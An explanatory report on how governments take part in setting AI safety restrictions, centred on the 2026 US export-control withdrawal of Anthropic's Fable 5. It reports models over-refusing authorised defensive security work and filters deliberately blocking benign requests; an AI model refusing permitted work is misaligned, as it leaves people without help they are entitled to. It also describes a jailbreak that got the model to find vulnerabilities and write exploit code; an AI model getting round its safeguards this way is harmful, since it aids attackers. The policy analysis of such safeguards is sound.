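# Governments' role in writing safety limits for commercial AI models, and how they are held to account for it

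## What are behaviour restrictions, and what part can a government play in them?

Behaviour restrictions are measures that stop a released AI model from doing something it is able to do, or that limit who may have it do so. Companies that sell access to large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, release their strongest models with these restrictions because the models' abilities can be misused. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help a network's owner repair them or help a thief break in. A model that knows enough biology to assist with a new drug may also know enough to assist with a weapon.

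For several years companies set these limits largely by themselves. Governments now take part too, mostly by testing models and telling developers what they find. In June 2026 the United States went much further, placing export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for all users. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company as "working closely with the government" during that training. What a government can do in such work depends on how developers build their limits.

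### The layers of restriction

No single safeguard stops all misuse, so developers stack several, an approach that engineers call defence in depth.

The innermost layer is the model itself, which the developer trains to refuse certain requests. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. The company writes a detailed policy, then trains the model on examples based on it, some written by people and some generated by machine. If the policy is vague about the boundary between permitted and forbidden work, the model refuses inconsistently.

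Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they judge potentially harmful. A classifier also starts from a written text, which Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains how it updated a classifier. Staff rewrote the rules, took comments from experts inside and outside the firm, produced new training examples from the revised text and retrained the classifier. Checking every exchange takes computing power, so some systems work in stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a check that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check that needs more.

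When a system blocks a request, it often reroutes it to a weaker model, which can answer but is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the rules for Fable 5.2 as of December 2026. A blocked biology request goes to Opus 5, and a request about offensive hacking techniques goes to the older Opus 4.8. A notice tells the user which model answered. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar approach from early 2026, when the company began sending suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

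Usage rules work by contract. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for "cyber abuse", which includes breaking into computer systems and using ordinary security techniques without authorisation. The ban applies even where the model would have complied. To enforce such rules, a company has to monitor use by searching past traffic for patterns of misuse and closing accounts. Monitoring also catches harm that builds up over many requests that each contribute little, which a filter can miss when it checks one request at a time. But it reduces users' privacy. Everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and some independent evaluators withheld their confidential test questions for that reason, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

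The outermost layer limits who can use a model. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before, or instead of, the general public. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers for vetted security workers. Daybreak Blue covers routine defence, such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and research. By November 2026, only customers with the Red tier could use OpenAI's newest models, the GPT-6.2 series, with reduced refusals.

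The developer usually decides nearly all of this. It writes the refusal policy and the classifier's rules, sets the threshold at which a filter triggers, picks the fallback model, drafts the terms of use and judges who counts as a legitimate defender. Customers have a small say. For example, once OpenAI approves an organisation for Daybreak, that organisation's administrators choose which staff may use it. Chinese and European law add some duties. Developers also vary strictness between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions that the more capable Opus 5.5 passes to it.

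The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, finds that developers have made progress on safeguards but that attackers still get past them at a high rate. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour and is therefore far more serious. The report also finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines. Classifiers, rerouting, monitoring and vetting all depend on the developer operating the model, as does, for the most part, any government order to withdraw it.

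### Strictness as a choice between harms

Every filter lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, which are called false positives. With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Filter B catches 99% and blocks 2%.

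| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 950 | 50 | about 50,000 |
| Filter B | 990 | 10 | about 200,000 |

Filter B stops 40 more harmful requests a day than filter A but blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 3,750 for each extra harmful one. It is the better choice only if a harmful request that gets through does, on average, more than 3,750 times the damage of a harmless request blocked by mistake. That seems clearly true of help with a biological weapon, but may not be true of help with a crude phishing email. The ratio also depends on the amount of misuse, which a developer can only estimate. If 2,000 of the daily requests were harmful, filter B would block about 1,875 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped. Because harmful requests are so rare in this example, nearly everyone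 blocked by either filter is innocent. About one blocked request in 54 is harmful under filter A, and about one in 200 under filter B.

Anthropic openly made such a choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was rerouted to a weaker model. Anthropic argued that refining the filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter and reported that biology-related reroutings had fallen by about 85%, but professional researchers in fields such as virology were still blocked.

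An average false-positive rate does not show which users are wrongly refused most often. Security workers are especially affected because many of their requests resemble an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested how leading models respond to requests for help with authorised defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off a system's weak points, and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software. Telling the model that the user had permission made a refusal more likely. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports similar complaints from the field, with many defenders facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

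Developers can soften the trade-off in several ways, such as building a better classifier. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At 10 million requests a day, that means 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. Rerouting makes each mistake less harmful, since the user still gets a weaker model's answer. Vetted access exempts the people whom a filter hurts most, but only if it reaches the layer that is doing the blocking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. Daybreak Blue, which removes the external filters, completed only 2.0%, because the model's own training still led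 it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained separately for Daybreak Red customers, completed 95.0%.

None of this determines the correct setting for a filter. Linder and colleagues propose scoring each request on five properties, including how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow and how often legitimate users make such requests. Each organisation would then set the final threshold according to its own tolerance for risk. But the people with most at stake, the possible victims of an attack and the users whose work a filter interrupts, mostly have no voice in that organisation. That is one reason for a government to want a say in where the threshold is set.

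### Testing bodies and regulators

Two kinds of government body might have a say in behaviour restrictions. A testing body examines models and reports what it finds, but a developer may ignore it. A regulator has legal powers, so a company that defies it breaks the law.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, but it has no power to ban them. The department set it up under that name in June 2025, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to make voluntary agreements with developers and help industry write voluntary standards. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same duties. The centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News'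 *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and safeguards and likewise has no power to ban models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which announced the institute under its original name, stated that it "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. The institute now calls itself a research organisation within a government department. That could change. In August 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

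The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. It can require a company to obtain a licence before exporting a product, and it can refuse the licence. It has no general mandate over AI safety.

In US car safety, one agency handles both testing and regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. For AI models, the United States has kept the tests and the legal powers in separate bodies, although CAISI and BIS answer to the same department.

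### A ladder of government roles

The things a government can do about a behaviour restriction form a rough ladder, from the least control over the result to the most.

1. Stating an outcome: the government says what it wants and leaves the method to the company. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, as ABC News reported.
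2. Testing: government staff probe a model or its safeguards. CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
3. Advising: officials suggest improvements, and the developer decides. CAISI and UK AISI commented on Anthropic's evidence requirements and its monitoring of released models, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).
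4. Co-designing: government staff take part in deciding what a restriction covers, how strict it is or how it is built. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear-weapons content with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads.
5. Approving a release: a model reaches users only once the government agrees. By Anthropic's account, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June 2026.
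6. Ordering a withdrawal: a legally binding act takes a released model off the market, or has that effect. Anthropic says that the directive of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from its two models, and that it shut out everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

The middle rungs overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI spent months attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded by changing its product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining parts of its classifiers. The institute's role began as testing, and its repeated feedback amounted to advice. It stopped short of co-design as long as OpenAI alone chose the remedies. If the institute had helped decide which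 biology questions the classifier should block, or at what threshold, its role would have become co-design, and the public could not easily have known.

A developer can leave the arrangement at any of the first four rungs, at least formally. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and they cannot co-design a classifier without its cooperation. A government can, however, order a model's withdrawal without the developer's consent. Approval can be voluntary or required by a legal bar. Anthropic described its work on the Fable 5 filter as "working closely with the government", which could equally mean testing, advice or co-design. The company did that work while a binding order kept the model offline.

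## What happened when the United States had Fable 5 withdrawn?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A US government order led the company to take it offline by about 10 p.m. that Friday, 12 June. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic and the Trump administration agree on most of this chronology, but they disagree about how serious the flaw that prompted the order was and whether the company refused to fix it.

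### From release to shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about the Mythos models. In April Anthropic had given the first of them to 12 American technology and finance companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals did. The programme grew quickly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the administration first threatened Anthropic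 with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos.

Fable 5 gave the general public access to the model underlying Mythos 5, with safeguards that Anthropic described at launch as stricter than ideal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the launch. If that is right, the government reversed its decision within three days.

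Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, notes that a source told Politico instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon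 does not discuss such conversations.

The two sides also give different timelines for Friday in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

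At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export, without prior public rulemaking. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered non-citizens living in the country, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models stayed available.

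On paper, the order restricted only foreigners, but its effect was to withdraw the model, which both sides say officials had already asked Anthropic to do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration knew the company could comply only by cutting off all access, though the effect was the same whether or not officials planned it. The order also affected users outside the United States. A British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and the European Union lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

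### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, published the government's version on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), and denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

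Other officials gave similar accounts. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this, saying that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

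In its public statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic focused on the flaw. It said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The company argued that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases.

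Both sides may be describing the same phone calls. Politico reported that Amodei spent the calls arguing that the bypass was narrow, and the models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. An official who had demanded a fix or a removal could reasonably call that a refusal, while Anthropic could just as reasonably say that it had asked for details and never declined to repair anything. Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail is somewhat weaker if Amazon had already told it about the flaw, as Herrera and Nolan report. But 90 minutes is very little time to work out which finding the government meant, reproduce it and retrain a filter.

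The two sides disagreed more deeply about how serious the problem was, because they measured different things. Anthropic looked at what the Amazon researchers had obtained. By 30 June, it had tested other models on the same material. It reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model, could also write the one exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

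The administration was more concerned with the capabilities the guardrail was meant to block. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. In response to Anthropic's warning about halting all releases, an official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5. It doesn't rule out that others could have got more with the same technique, as the administration feared. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. If true, that would settle the matter in the government's favour, but the Fox Business report includes no evidence for it, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to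 Mythos.

Concerns about China may also have played a part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times (2026), found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. The letter apparently named a type of danger without explaining why these two models posed it.

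In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, declined to confirm to Congress whether Jassy had contacted the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When committee members asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. No CAISI evaluation from before the order appears to be public.

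### The negotiations and the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Officials described different conditions for the models' return, which may have been part of the difficulty. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. An official quoted by Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could meet the first condition by retraining a filter, but it had no control over the second, and many security experts doubt that any developer can meet the third.

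The later rounds of talks went better. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed hands-off. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, also report that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed their security concerns.

The government made its first concession on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate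 safeguards were in place, but he kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For the next four days, therefore, some users had legal access to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The government was evidently prepared to rely on knowing who the users were.

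On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that, according to Lutnick's third letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

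Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for US organisations, but not for everyone who had used it, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. Months later, when it launched the successor model Mythos 5.1, it again limited access to US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government on wider access. The government therefore still influenced who could use the model after its formal order had ended.

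### The new filter

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remainder the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

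The 99% figure comes from the developer and covers only one technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting through. If a technique worked on exactly 1% of attempts and every attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on its other layers to deal with this, chiefly monitoring that lets it spot repeated attempts and shut them down.

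Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. Without one, nobody outside the company can weigh false positives against false negatives, as in the earlier example of filters A and B.

Fable 5 already blocked many harmless requests by design. Anthropic had set its cyber classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably benign requests, larger than in any of its previous launches, so that a jailbreak would have to get through the margin before reaching anything dangerous. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers got only into this margin, obtaining help with routine defensive work that the filter blocks out of caution. The remedy therefore tightened the filter around behaviour that Anthropic considered low-risk.

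The choice of fallback model makes this stranger, because Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the new classifier often passes a blocked request to a model that can do much the same thing, which does little to hinder an attacker. The arrangement makes more sense if, as the government believed, the technique was worrying because it might lead to abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

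CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own verdict, so the public has only the account of the company under test. If that account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the Commerce Department acted against the model. The praise and the order are compatible, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw, but the praise is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that the order rested on the kind of assessment CAISI makes.

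Neither side has explained what part the government played in training the classifier. Someone had to decide which behaviour it should block. Amazon's report supplied an example, but a classifier needs a rule that covers similar cases, and a rule about finding software flaws can be narrow or can cover much of ordinary programming. Someone also had to set the threshold at which the classifier triggers, and so accept the extra false positives. Anthropic may have made both decisions alone and given the result to CAISI for testing. Officials may equally have asked for a broader rule or a stricter threshold, which would count as co-design.

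It is also unclear whether the government lifted the controls because of the classifier. Sacks had said from the start that he wanted them lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw, and they ended once the company had a patch, which suggests that they did depend on the classifier. But the three undertakings that Reuters found in Lutnick's letter concern future conduct and do not include a particular classifier. The letter also lifted the controls on Mythos 5, whose main protection is that few people may use it. Axios and Bloomberg reported after the 26 June letter that they could not establish how Anthropic had satisfied the government. Lutnick said on 30 June that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to the classifier, the undertakings or both.

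### Commitments and a scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government on the day the controls ended.

1. Early access: for models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, chosen government partners may test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them.
2. Information sharing: the company will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and provide its threat reports before publication.
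3. Joint research: it will set up dedicated teams for shared priorities and supply computing power for government testing.
4. A common standard: it will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first two promises formalise testing and make it earlier and faster. None of the four gives officials a say over what a filter covers or how strict it is. Lutnick's wording, as Reuters reports it, is looser, because "protocols" for future models could include such decisions. Anthropic presents its promises as voluntary, but it has a strong reason to keep them and interpret them generously, because it knows the department may bring back the controls.

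The company also proposed a draft scale that scores the seriousness of a jailbreak on four criteria. It argued that each new jailbreak creates much uncertainty because developers have no shared standard for deciding which findings are urgent, and governments have none for deciding when to act.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert |
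| Breadth | The technique works only for narrow targets | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is widely known and available online |

The first criterion reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. If weaker models can already do what the jailbroken model did, the score is low, however alarming the bypass looks. This is a sensible measure of added danger, but it means the same jailbreak is rated less serious each time a competitor releases a more capable model. The scale alone would not have ended the dispute. Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding low on capability gain and breadth, while an official who believed the technique unlocked Mythos's full abilities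 would have scored it high on both. They would still have needed to agree on what the technique could do, which requires a tester they both trust.

The draft of 30 June set no score at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should step in. Anthropic promised only to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners joined the drafting, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was not among the initial group. The scale will have trouble becoming the industry's common measure because one of the largest developers had no part in writing it.

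### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic has since loosened Fable's filters twice. The first change, in August, concerned biology, which had played no part in the June order. In its account of that change, Anthropic mentions outside experts but no government role.

The second came with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because the company now allowed the public model to search for software vulnerabilities. This behaviour was at the centre of the June case and was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Writing exploits remained off limits, and the system still sent such requests to a weaker model, along with requests for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with permission to find its weak points).

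Anthropic says that two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the new cyber safeguards, and that it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. It credits the US government as a partner in a separate programme that gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does not say whether officials took part in the decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, or whether they had to approve it.

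## Can a developer refuse a voluntary government review?

Developers may legally decline the review under Executive Order 14409, which invites them to show the government their most capable models before release. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5. No developer of a leading model appears to have declined publicly, and the order's wording only partly explains why.

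### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designates a model that scores above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model" after consulting other cyber and technology officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Because the test is classified, a developer cannot simply run it on its own model, although the agencies may share their assessments. The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had ordinary hacking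 skills would not qualify, even though Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

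The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public then waits. A developer could complete the full review and still face weeks of restricted release. The order provides for testing and lets officials help choose the first users, but it gives them no say over which requests a model refuses or how strict its classifiers are.

The best-known clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already have, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to agencies. Section 5 also states that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer could not use the clause to sue. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement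 on Fable 5 later that month without contradicting the order's wording, even if doing so went against the order's spirit.

According to The Next Web, an earlier, much stricter draft would have made a 90-day review mandatory and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's advantage in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the version he signed. At that point, they had good reason to think participation would be voluntary.

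### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI went through a review before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

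Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful. The source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The executive order gives the Commerce Secretary only a consulting role, but Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

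OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts of who chose those companies differ. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on reporting by The Information, describes the administration approving them case by case. OpenAI would still formally decide who got the model if it only shared the list, but not if it needed approval for each company.

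OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary but disliked the arrangement. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and network defenders. It said it had agreed because a limited preview looked like the strongest path to a broad release. On social media, Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open one.

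The broad release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In the meantime, CAISI had done more testing, and OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", but a White House official disputed this in the same article, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also said that the executive order bars mandatory licensing, but this overstates what the clause does.

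The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI had a model ready for general release, held it back at the government's request and released it after further testing and meetings with officials. It may have had every right to go ahead on 26 June, but a person familiar with the matter understood the end of the wait as permission.

The government's known requests concerned timing and access. No report describes officials asking OpenAI to retrain a classifier, widen a refusal policy or change a threshold. They may have done so, since they had said they wanted adequate safeguards and would have had many chances to ask during two weeks of testing with OpenAI's engineers nearby. If they did, the public cannot tell which of GPT-5.6's restrictions came from OpenAI and which came from the government.

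### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration does not plan to publish it, so nearly everything known about its content comes from unnamed people who attended the White House meetings on 4 August or heard about them afterwards.

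Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the participants and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Companies had already seen a draft and sent back edits, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). At the August meeting, they could not scan or photograph the final document, so they have been working largely from memory.

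The leaked definition of a covered frontier model differs from the one in the order. Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework (2026)* cites sources who said that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" but does not clearly define either term. One source summarized the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. That may work for the few leading firms, which do know, but it is much less useful to firms just behind them. It also lets officials decide after the fact that a model should have been submitted for review.

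According to the sources, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The review lasts up to 30 days and involves officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The sources also said "employees" would have limited access during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, a company would have to restrict its internal use of a new model while the government examined it. But the order also requires protection against insider risk when the government handles a model, so the limit may apply to officials instead.

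Officials who review a nearly finished model can test the version that customers will get, because the developer has already trained the model and its safety classifiers. But substantial changes at that stage would probably delay the launch, so requesting them is costly for the company and awkward for a government that calls the process voluntary. It is much easier for officials to ask the company to start with a smaller group of users.

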